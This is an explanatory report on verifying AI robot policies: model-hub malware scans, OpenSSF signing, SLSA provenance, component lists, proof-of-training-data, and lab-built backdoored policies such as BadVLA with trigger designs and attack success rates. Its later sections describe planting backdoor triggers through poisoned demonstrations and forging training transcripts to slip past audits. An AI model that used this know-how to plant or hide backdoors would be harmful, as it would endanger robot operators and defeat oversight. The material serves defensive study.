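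Nvidia has announced that it will acquire Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026) already referred to the "purchase by Nvidia" on 11 November in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, but the announcement alone does not establish that the sale is complete. If the sale goes through, Nvidia, which makes the GR00T robot models, will also control the site where many users get competing models, including its scanners and removal policy.

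### What a scan can count

Hub scanners inspect files for largely different problems. Picklescan looks for dangerous function calls, antivirus programs look for known malware, and Düzgün's tool reads templates and checks for data after the last tensor. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners gave no alert for Mir2k's two models.

Published counts therefore vary enormously depending on what each scan looks for. AI Shield Daily (2026) cites a scan by the security company Protect AI that found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about 1.3% of more than four million. The four million figure probably counts versions of the same model separately, since the hub had fewer than 3.3 million public repositories in November 2026. Düzgün's five repositories are about one in 655,000.

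Most of this gap probably comes from definitions. A suspicious issue can be a harmless pickle that calls an unusual function, and ReversingLabs notes that code inside a pickle is not always malicious. Düzgün's count covers two methods, poisoned chat templates and programs hidden after the last tensor. Only the second is specific to GGUF, but all five malicious models were in that format. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the five models were about one in 45,000.

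The scan also covered only repositories that were available at the time. Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX agent's 13 repositories two days before and removed the fake Privacy Filter in May, so neither could appear in the results. Acronis, another security company, investigated separate abuse of the hub and told SecurityWeek that the true scale of that abuse was probably greater than it had found.

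These numbers can't be used to estimate how many models have a learned backdoor. If the hub holds N robot policies, a fraction p of them have a backdoor, and a scan detects a fraction s of those, the expected number of detections is N × p × s. A file scanner cannot distinguish backdoored weights from clean ones, so s is close to zero for learned triggers. The scan would therefore find almost nothing whether p was one in a million or one in ten.

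Estimating the share of policies that contain a trigger would require a test of learned behaviour with a known detection rate. If researchers tested 300 randomly chosen policies with a method that caught every trigger, and found no triggers, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of policies contained one. If the method caught only half of all triggers, the limit would rise to 2%, and if it caught a tenth, to about 10%. The researchers would also need to know the detection rate for the triggers that real attackers use, which may differ from the ones they practised on.

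None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a learned trigger in a public robot policy. They are also poor evidence that no such policy exists, because the investigators were looking for hostile code and altered templates, and those searches would miss the kind of backdoor that researchers have trained into robot policies in the laboratory.

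## OpenSSF model signing: what a signature on weights proves

Several of the attacks on Hugging Face relied on confusion about who had published a file, a problem that digital signatures address. A publisher computes a signature from the files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the files have not changed since.

The main scheme for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others developed through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format in June.

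### How OMS signs a folder of files

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration, normalisation statistics and tokenizer.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who alters a file now produces a hash that disagrees with the manifest, and anyone who alters the manifest invalidates the signature.
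4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the program also records the signature in a public log.
5. The user's program checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. Every file has to match.

The signature goes into a separate file, usually named `model.sig`, so signing leaves the model unchanged. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers in this file. The manifest is the innermost, an envelope around it adds the signature, and the outer bundle holds whatever a user needs to verify the signature, such as a certificate or a log entry.

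A single manifest also makes it possible to detect when someone has combined files from different releases. If the publisher signed each file separately, every signature would still verify, as Red Hat points out. A robot could then run genuine weights with genuine statistics from another arm.

Hashing takes up most of the signing time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a 14 GB language model in 1.4 seconds on a large server, while Llama 3.1 405B, at about 2.3 TB, took 32 minutes. For large files, the program can hash chunks C₁ to Cₙ separately (1 GB each by default) and then hash the list of results, giving H(H(C₁)‖…‖H(Cₙ)). Verification needs the same hashing plus about 6 milliseconds, and it works offline. SmolVLA's weights file is under 1 GB, so even a modest computer could probably check it in seconds.

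### Short-lived certificates and ordinary keys

A user also needs to know whose key made the signature. In the traditional arrangement, the publisher generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret and distributes the public one, often inside a certificate that names its owner. The signing software's page on PyPI, the Python package site, shows how to do this with a few commands. This method requires no outside service, so it suits a factory with an isolated network. However, a thief who copies the private key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name until users stop trusting the key.

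Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The signing program creates a temporary key pair, and the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to that identity. Meiklejohn and colleagues give ten minutes as a typical lifetime for the certificate. Once the program has signed the manifest, the publisher no longer needs the private key.

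The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, where entries can be added but not removed. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The log arranges its entries as a tree of hashes, and the proof contains the neighbouring hashes along the path from the entry to the root. In a balanced tree with a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can verify the model with this evidence even after the certificate has expired.

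The log lets a publisher look for signatures made in its name without its approval, including any by a rogue employee. The idea comes from web security, where engineers created public logs of website certificates after attackers broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011, so that a site's owner could spot a fraudulent one. These logs expose misuse after it happens, and only if somebody monitors them.

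### One signed policy and three attacks

Suppose a supplier fine-tunes SmolVLA for the warehouse's packing arm, signs the model folder through Sigstore with its company release account, and uploads the folder and signature to Hugging Face. The warehouse operator downloads them and checks the signature against the account and login provider named in the contract.

| What happened before the check | Do the files match the manifest? | Is the signer the expected one? | Result |
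|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Someone edited one file | No | Yes | Rejected |
| An attacker replaced the policy and signed the replacement | Yes | No | Rejected |
| The supplier unknowingly signed a poisoned policy | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

If an intruder doubles the elbow's standard deviation in the statistics file, the file's hash changes and the signature check fails. Red Hat ran a similar test on IBM's Granite 3.2 language model. The signed model passed the check, then failed it after the tester deleted the model's configuration file.

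The check covers only the files in the manifest. SmolVLA's preprocessing can fetch a tokenizer from another repository at load time, and checking the supplier's signature would not detect a change there. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* exploits releases in which the publisher signs the weights but not the templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and verifying the signature when the model runs would block it. Operators should also look at any files that a verification command skips. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* skips two Git-related paths, which is harmless, but skipping a processing file could hide an attack.

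Suppose an attacker steals the supplier's Hugging Face token, uploads a backdoored policy and signs it with their own account. The signature is cryptographically valid, because Sigstore issues certificates to anyone who can log in through an approved provider. The operator can catch the swap by comparing the signer's identity with the one in the contract. A comparison with the identity given in the repository's description might miss it, because the attacker could have changed that too.

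What a signature proves also depends on where signing takes place. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, that automatically signs each upload under the uploader's Kaggle account. Automatic signing is much easier for publishers, but a thief who could upload through the supplier's account would probably also obtain a valid supplier signature. The supplier could still discover the theft by noticing an unexpected entry in the public log.

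An attacker could also reinstall an older policy that the supplier signed, and its signature would still verify. To catch this, the operator needs to record the hash of the approved release and check each installation against it.

A model can be poisoned and still carry a valid signature from its real publisher. For example, someone could slip altered demonstrations into the supplier's training data. The supplier trains the policy, sees normal test results and signs it in good faith. The signature check passes on every robot, but the arm still fails when a red mug comes into view. The signature proves that the supplier's account approved these exact files. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show what the model does or how the publisher produced it.

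### SLSA and the training run

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for evidence about how a producer made a piece of software. Its build levels concern provenance, meaning a record of who built the software, by what process and from which inputs. SLSA's *Tracks* lists 1.2 as the current version. Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA and Sigstore to machine learning models.

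Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training code to source code, training data to some of a program's dependencies, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the finished program. The table applies this comparison to the levels of SLSA's *Build* track.

| Level | Requirement for software | Equivalent for a fine-tuned policy | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Weights with no training record | Nothing |
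| L1 | The build platform produces provenance | A record of the training code, base checkpoint and demonstrations | Honest mistakes, such as starting from the wrong checkpoint |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | A training service signs the record | Changes to the weights after training |
| L3 | The platform isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps | The customer's training script cannot reach the key or affect other jobs | Interference during training |

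A producer can easily forge an L1 record, and many robot fine-tunes probably could not get beyond L1 today. For example, a laboratory can fine-tune SmolVLA on its own workstation, where the person training the policy may also control the record. Reaching L2 would mean moving the job to a hosted service that generates and signs the record of what it ran.

Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. L3's isolation between jobs would make such interference harder, but it would not stop an employee with permission to change the training code or data.

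An L3 record can be accurate even when the training it describes created a backdoor. If the supplier trains on poisoned demonstrations, the platform still records the dataset, runs the approved code and signs a truthful statement. If someone later discovers the poisoning, the operator can use the record to identify every policy trained on that dataset.

The operator must also decide what a correct record should contain. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of software package registries, lists three ways SLSA offers to set this expectation. The user can trust the first release and compare later ones with it, the producer can state what to expect, or the source repository can contain the expectation. For a robot policy, the contract could name the base checkpoint's commit, the dataset's hash and the training service. Trusting the first release would be risky because it might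 already contain a backdoor.

### Where the software analogy fails

| Software control | Counterpart for weights | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Fix the commit or hash of a checkpoint | Pinning keeps a backdoor in place as reliably as it keeps changes out |
| Signatures | Sign the complete release with OMS | Fine-tuning or conversion produces new files that the original signature does not cover |
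| Dependency lists | List the base models, datasets and tools | A developer can replace a faulty library, but deleting a dataset does not remove its effect on trained weights |
| Source review | Read the training code and inspect demonstrations | The weights are numbers with no readable source, and poisoned demonstrations may look ordinary |
| Reproducible builds | Repeat the training or conversion and compare hashes | Small differences in arithmetic change the output, and an exact repeat also reproduces a backdoor |
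| Vulnerability scanning | Search the files, weights or behaviour for signs of a trigger | Software scanners can look up known flaws, whereas an attacker can invent a new trigger for each model |
| Recall | Withdraw the checkpoint and warn its users | Copies and fine-tuned descendants remain, and a repair may require retraining |

Models lag far behind ordinary software in reproducibility. Independent developers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system, and get identical bytes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for the same property in GGUF language models. These are usually quantized, meaning the weights are stored at lower precision so the model fits on a smaller computer. None of the 198 popular repositories they studied recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion under the study's rules.

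Most of the missing information was about the computer that did the conversion. Source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories, but none recorded the compiler and processor settings. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced none of the files in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format. When they added one missing compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed conversion recipe, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on ordinary PC processors. Better records could therefore let others check much of this step, and repeating a conversion is a much smaller task than repeating a training run.

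Robot policies can be converted too. The card for NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, a policy that picks up apples with a humanoid robot, lists ONNX Runtime and TensorRT as ways to run it faster. Both normally use a converted copy of the model, so even if the publisher had signed the original weights, that signature would not match the files on the robot. The organisation that converts the policy needs to sign the result. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a new signature after any such change, including fine-tuning.

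Publishers also have weaker means of recalling models. Robocurve, which publishes a fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.7, asks users on its model card (*GR00T N1.7*) to pin the revision for exact reproduction and promises to announce any replacement in a field called `new_version`. A robot that loads the pinned revision will keep running it unless someone reads the card or sets up a tool to watch that field. Recalling a popular base model such as SmolVLA is a much larger task because it has thousands of fine-tuned descendants, and Hugging Face cannot withdraw private copies.

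### The argument over signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues present signing as a practical first step that hubs could introduce without waiting for every training library to change. Users currently have to trust a publisher's description of a model and trust that nobody has taken over the publisher's account. On the risk of account takeover, the paper cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. The paper also addresses the objection that signing is premature and adds too much overhead for such a young field. Its timing results answer the overhead concern well, at least for models the size of a robot policy.

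CoSAI makes a broader case based on signed claims. An integrity claim identifies the exact files, a provenance claim describes how the producer made them, and a property claim reports something else, such as a test score. The user decides whose claims to trust and can withdraw that trust if one proves false. CoSAI also argues that signing eliminates the risk of a hub secretly altering a model. That is right if the user verifies the signature against an identity obtained from outside the hub, but a "signed" badge displayed by the hub doesn't protect against this risk.

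The main objection to signing is that a poisoned model can have a valid signature. Liu and Tsai make this point about conversion, where a dishonest converter can add a backdoor and sign the result under its own name. Supporters of signing accept this limit but disagree with critics about how much the remaining benefits matter.

Against backdoors, accountability is probably the weaker benefit of signing. Users can withdraw trust from a dishonest publisher only after someone finds the trigger, and a well-designed trigger may stay hidden for the robot's whole working life. Even if someone finds it, the signature identifies whoever released the policy, a supplier who may also be a victim of whoever poisoned the demonstrations.

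A stronger argument for signing is that other checks depend on knowing which files they covered. If a laboratory tests a policy for triggers, its report applies only to the files it tested. A signed property claim can tie the result to the hashes of those files, and the operator can then confirm that the robot is loading the same ones. The claim is only as reliable as the test, but without that link even an excellent test reveals little about the policy on a particular robot.

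### Adoption in 2026

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign commits, the recorded changes to a repository, but few did so in the years studied. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues put the share below 2%, based on that study and a later one.

NVIDIA has gone furthest with OMS. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that it has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore and publishes the identity that users should expect, but it still labels the feature experimental.

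Many users probably never check these signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's model-serving software compares checksums automatically, but users must verify signatures separately. They have to find the right model version, download the model, signature and NVIDIA certificate, and then run the check. The certificate comes from the same online service as the catalogue, so a cautious operator should keep a copy and investigate if the certificate changes.

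*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) also describes checks at download as mostly manual. One exception is a Red Hat product for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. The product can verify a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, but only for jobs the operator has labelled for checking.

Archived file lists show no OMS signature in the public repositories of two major robot policies. Hugging Face's *Super-squash branch 'main' using huggingface_hub* lists 13 files for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, including the weights and statistics, but no signature file. SmolVLA's base repository had none in September 2025 either. Both publishers may have added signatures since, and OMS allows them to store a signature elsewhere. NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue, but that doesn't help someone who downloads GR00T from Hugging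 Face, where NVIDIA's card for the apple-picking policy directs users for the base model.

The hub displays other marks that a user could mistake for an OMS signature. The repository page for NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B* shows "verified" beside the commit, but this label applies to the commit and does not give users a signature they can check against NVIDIA's certificate. Hugging Face's page for *model-00001-of-00002.safetensors*, one of the two weights files, shows a SHA-256 hash. Because the hub supplies both the file and the hash, a match does not show that NVIDIA published the file.

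An operator can sign an unsigned policy after approving it. The operator downloads one pinned commit, adds every file that the policy would otherwise fetch from elsewhere, signs the complete folder with the company's own key, and has each robot check the signature just before loading the policy. The signature can't establish who made the original weights, but it prevents later changes to the files, on the hub or inside the company, from reaching a robot unnoticed.

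## Records and proofs of how weights were trained

An operator who signs a policy after approving it can detect later changes, but the signature is not evidence of how the weights were produced. Suppose the supplier of the warehouse's packing policy claims to have fine-tuned smolvla_base for 20,000 steps on 50 demonstrations and nothing else. The operator could ask for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the supplier provides | What it supports | How a dishonest supplier could cheat |
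|---|---|---|---|
| Component list | A file listing base models and datasets | The supplier's own account of what it used | Leave a dataset out |
| Ancestry test | The policy, or access to its outputs | Descent from a particular base model | Alter the policy until the resemblance fades |
| Attested training | A hardware-signed report of the run | A known program processed known inputs | Break the hardware's protection |
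| Training transcript | Data, settings and intermediate checkpoints | This training process leads to these weights | Forge a stretch that nobody re-runs |

### Component lists and the Cyber Resilience Act

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components in a machine-readable format. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe models and datasets. *Minimum Elements*, a planning page for the SBOM-scoring tool sbomqs, describes how to do this in CycloneDX. The model is a component of type `machine-learning-model`, with its training method recorded in an attached model card, and each training dataset is a component of type `data`.

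In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists the seven groups of entries, including models and dataset properties. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

A full list for the warehouse's policy would include the 50 demonstrations, smolvla_base, and smolvla_base's backbone and 481 datasets. The supplier could only copy most of these entries from other people's claims. Neither format tests whether the entries are true or whether any are missing. Like SLSA records, though, an honestly compiled list can help an operator trace a poisoned dataset after someone discovers it.

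The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to document their components, including by drawing up a machine-readable SBOM, according to the annex reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, and manufacturers do not have to publish it. This requirement and most of the Act's others apply from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

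The Act's wording does not settle whether the list must include weights. It defines software as computer code, and a weights file contains numbers that code reads, so a manufacturer could argue either way. The European Commission issued guidance on 27 July, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it is non-binding. It is safer to read the Act as counting a policy installed on a robot sold in the EU among the robot's components. Even so, a list limited to top-level dependencies could include smolvla_base but omit the 481 datasets. A hobbyist who uploads a checkpoint for free probably does not have to supply a list.

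### Testing whether one model descends from another

An ancestry test can check one entry in a component list without relying on the supplier's word. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model usually still behaves much like its parent. They send the same random prompts to both models and count how often the next token matches. For T prompts, the similarity is

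μ = (number of matching tokens) ÷ T

A high μ alone proves little, because unrelated language models also agree on many prompts. The test therefore also compares the suspected child with several unrelated control models. If the child matches the suspected parent on 60% of prompts and the closest control on 40%, a statistical test checks whether chance could plausibly explain the gap.

Across more than 600 language models, 90 to 95% of the pairs that the test flagged were truly parent and child, and the test found 80 to 90% of all such pairs. A company searching for descendants of a backdoored base model could therefore miss 10 to 20% of them. The evaluation also did not cover attempts to evade the test. Someone who knows the method could hide a model's parent by adding noise to the model's outputs or retraining it heavily.

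A robot policy would need a different measure of similarity. SmolVLA generates continuous movements from random noise, so a tester would have to give both models the same noise and measure the distance between their action chunks. An operator who has both sets of weights can compare them directly, as in the earlier example that found 197 identical tensors. Neither method shows what the supplier added during fine-tuning, because a policy fine-tuned on poisoned demonstrations may resemble its base as closely as one fine-tuned on clean demonstrations.

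### Training inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that protects code and data even from the machine's operating system. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that the hardware can also prove to a remote party which program is running there, using a measurement such as a hash to identify it. An operator can therefore get evidence about the run without having to trust the company that owns the computer.

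To support the supplier's claim, the program would need to hash the base checkpoint and the demonstrations, train the policy, hash the result and include all three hashes in its signed report. Without the input hashes, the report would show only that the approved program ran. This resembles the highest SLSA build level, except that a chip maker, rather than the training platform, provides the guarantee.

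Most trusted environments run on ordinary processors, which are often too slow for full training runs. Newer systems extend the protection to graphics processors (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which Intel hardware isolates the main program, NVIDIA hardware isolates the GPU, and the connection between them is encrypted. The remote party checks one report from the Intel hardware and another from the NVIDIA hardware.

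Large models can exceed the memory of one protected machine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes training outside the protected machine and re-running only samples of the training inside it. The method divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few steps, and records the values at the edges of each block. Those values determine everything inside the block, so the protected machine can check one block without loading the whole model.

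A small robot policy probably doesn't need this. Fine-tuning SmolVLA fits on a single GPU, so a supplier with suitable hardware could run the whole job in a protected environment. The operator would then have to trust Intel and NVIDIA instead of the supplier. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected hardware from their analysis.

### Proof-of-training-data

A supplier without such hardware can provide a detailed record and let someone else repeat parts of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this kind of protocol a proof-of-training-data. The trainer gives a verifier a transcript containing the dataset, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints saved during the run. Each pair of neighbouring checkpoints defines a segment of the run.

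Researchers had already broken an earlier scheme of this type, Proof-of-Learning (2021). *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) distinguishes forward forgeries, where the attacker trains with false data or methods, from reverse forgeries, where the attacker invents a sequence of checkpoints and then constructs data or settings to fit it. This can leave one model with two valid-looking transcripts. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that the model then appears to have been both trained and not trained on the same example.

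Choi and colleagues block the known reverse forgeries by making the random choices in training depend on the dataset. The trainer hashes every example d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes with a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the trainer later changes one bit of one example, the seed changes, and the old checkpoints no longer match the starting weights and order that the new seed produces.

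Fine-tuning weakens this defence because the starting weights come from the base model. The seed can still fix the order of the demonstrations, and the verifier can check the starting weights against the published hash of smolvla_base. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from its own attempts, because the trainer cannot commit to data that does not exist yet.

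#### Cheap checks on every segment

The verifier first looks for signs that the trainer really used the stated data. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than similar examples it has not. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. On average, M should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained d. The verifier also looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, which can indicate extra training.

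These checks use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any re-runs. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Computing the loss on an example takes about a third as much compute as a training step on it, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%.

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run. When they joined two separate runs, the weights jumped sharply at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. Inserting fabricated checkpoints between the runs smoothed the jump, but those checkpoints failed the memorisation test.

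Secretly added data was harder to catch. The memorisation test could not detect it because the verifier had no copy of the hidden examples. However, adding 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary text produced a visible spike in the weight changes, and re-running the segment exposed the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected, and that the protocol "cannot yet detect copyright violations or spot inserted backdoors".

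Robot fine-tuning also repeats its data many times, whereas the model in these experiments saw most of its data once. Suppose the 50 demonstrations last 15 seconds each at 30 frames a second, and each training step uses 64 frames. The supplier's 20,000 steps then cover the 22,500 frames about 57 times. The protocol needs at least two checkpoints per pass to verify the order, so the supplier would have to save about 114 checkpoints, or roughly 100 GB if each is the size of SmolVLA's weights file. The memorisation test may also work less well, because by the second pass the model has already seen every frame.

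#### Why re-runs need a tolerance

To re-run a segment, the verifier loads the segment's first checkpoint, trains on the stated data in the stated order, and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint. The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. If the weights moved about 10 units in each run and the results are 0.1 apart, the error is about 1%.

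An honest re-run can still have an error above zero, because computers round after each addition and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. These small differences accumulate over the vast number of additions in training.

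The verifier accepts any error below a chosen limit. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker can build up hidden changes while staying within that limit. Choi and colleagues also warn that a very small change to the weights might be enough to insert a backdoor.

Later research tries to eliminate the differences:

- *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) starts from the idea of rounding both sides' results. A value close to a rounding boundary could still go up on one GPU and down on another, so the trainer records which way it went. This produced identical training results on three different NVIDIA GPU designs.
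- Xia and colleagues use matching GPUs and software with fixed calculation settings. They reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested exactly, on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the settings and record-keeping lengthened training by 13 to 50%.
- Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, force every type of hardware to add numbers in the same order. Anyone can repeat a step of their language model's training on an ordinary PC or Mac and get identical bits, but the original training took about five times as long as with standard optimised software.

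### How much a random sample catches

Re-running a segment costs as much as training it did, so a verifier with a large model can afford only a few. Suppose the transcript has 100 segments, the supplier forged five, and the verifier re-runs ten at random. The first forged segment escapes if it is among the 90 unchecked ones, a chance of 90 in 100. The next then escapes with a chance of 89 in 99, and so on. The chance of catching at least one is

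1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96) ≈ 42%

| Forged segments out of 100 | Chance of catching one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 5 | 42% | 45 |
| 10 | 67% | 25 |
| 20 | 90% | 13 |

These figures hold only if re-running a forged segment always exposes it. An attacker who needs to tamper only briefly is more likely to escape detection, and this may well describe someone planting a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few examples were enough to add a backdoor to a language model.

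The verifier must choose which segments to re-run after the supplier has committed to the transcript. Otherwise, the supplier can forge only the segments it knows won't be checked. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest choosing them with a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger. They tested this on very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some re-running is necessary because, in their experiments, none of the statistical tests they tried could distinguish honest runs from invented ones that copied genuine training statistics.

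Focusing checks on suspicious segments can shorten an audit, but it can also lengthen it. Xia and colleagues directed most of their checks to steps with unusual reported losses or weight changes. When the trainer had altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, this cut the median audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the trainer had skipped updates, none of the skipped steps looked unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than random checking. The trainer also supplies the figures used to choose which steps to check, so a careful cheater can smooth them.

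For a policy as small as SmolVLA, the verifier can re-run every training segment instead of a sample. This would take about as long as the original four-hour training run, plus loading time. If the supplier used the same type of GPU with fixed calculation settings, the verifier could also require an exact match. However, an operator that re-runs every segment has repeated the training itself and has little need for the supplier's copy.

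### A truthful record of poisoned training

A verified transcript, like a signature or an SLSA record, does not show that the training data was clean. Suppose someone altered five of the 50 demonstrations to plant the red-mug trigger before an honest supplier received them. The operator could re-run all 100 segments and get identical weights, so the policy would pass verification with its backdoor intact.

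More checking of the training process can't detect poisoned data that the trainer has declared, because every step of the training was correct. Xia and colleagues place such data outside their threat model, and their simulation gives it a detection rate of 0% by design. Attested hardware would also sign an accurate hash of the poisoned dataset.

A verified training transcript makes it easier to look for poisoning because it shows the operator which data to inspect. Without one, a supplier could train on 55 demonstrations and show the operator only 50 clean ones. A complete and exact re-run of the training confirms that the demonstrations the operator was shown, together with the base model, account for the finished weights.

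A reviewer inspecting training recordings should watch the videos, plot the joint positions, and check whether the recorded actions suit the task. On video, the reviewer might notice a red mug that appears only in failed attempts, but the trigger in *State Backdoor* is a starting arm position, which could look normal on camera. Even a careful review can miss a trigger designed to look ordinary.

### Fine-tuning in-house

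An operator can avoid much of this by recording its own demonstrations and training the policy itself. A four-hour training run on an A100 costs $8 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so ten attempts cost $80. Staff time will probably cost more. Fifty 15-second demonstrations contain less than 13 minutes of video per camera, but people also have to set up the scene, repeat failed recordings, inspect the data and test the result.

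This removes the risk that the fine-tuning service or the outside demonstration supplier plants a backdoor. A dishonest employee could still plant one, as could an attacker who places a trigger object in the room while the operator is recording. Keeping the dataset's hash, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints would let a second team repeat the run later.

A trustworthy base model is the harder requirement to meet. Watching the roughly 22,900 episodes used to train smolvla_base once, from one camera, would take about 95 hours at 15 seconds per episode. The 2025 snapshot of its repository contained only the finished weights, so an outsider could not use it to re-run segments of the original training. An operator could instead train a new action expert on the vision-language backbone, but would lose what the base model had learned from those episodes and would still depend on the backbone's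 publisher.

*OPEN-1B* suggests that a better-documented base model is feasible. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, more than three times the size of SmolVLA, and released the full dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and the tools to repeat any training step. The run took 29.5 days on six servers with eight GPUs each. Until robot policies come with similar records, an operator who fine-tunes in-house still has to trust the base model's publisher, and a trigger in the base model can survive fine-tuning on clean demonstrations.

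## Backdoored robot policies in the laboratory: BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA

Researchers have built policies much like the backdoored one in the warehouse example. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, illustrates three of them on one simulated task, in which a robot arm should put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With the BadVLA trigger in view, the arm moves away from the objects. With GoBA, it picks up and carries a box marked as toxic instead. With DropVLA, it goes to a correct object, but its gripper opens partway through the task.

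The original studies of all three attacks used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, with four suites of ten tasks each covering spatial relationships, different objects, different goals and long, multi-step tasks. All three studies attacked OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters that produces each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words.

### BadVLA: the task fails

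*BadVLA*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, assumes that the attacker is the outsourced trainer described earlier, with full access to the model. It gives no poisoning rate because this attacker does not rely on slipping altered examples into someone else's data.

The researchers tried three triggers: a block of pixels added to the camera image, a red mug and a red stick. The mug and stick were simulated objects. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the results were:

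| Trigger | Clean success, unattacked model | Clean success, backdoored model | Success with trigger present | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.3% | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.0% | 1.3% | 96.1% |

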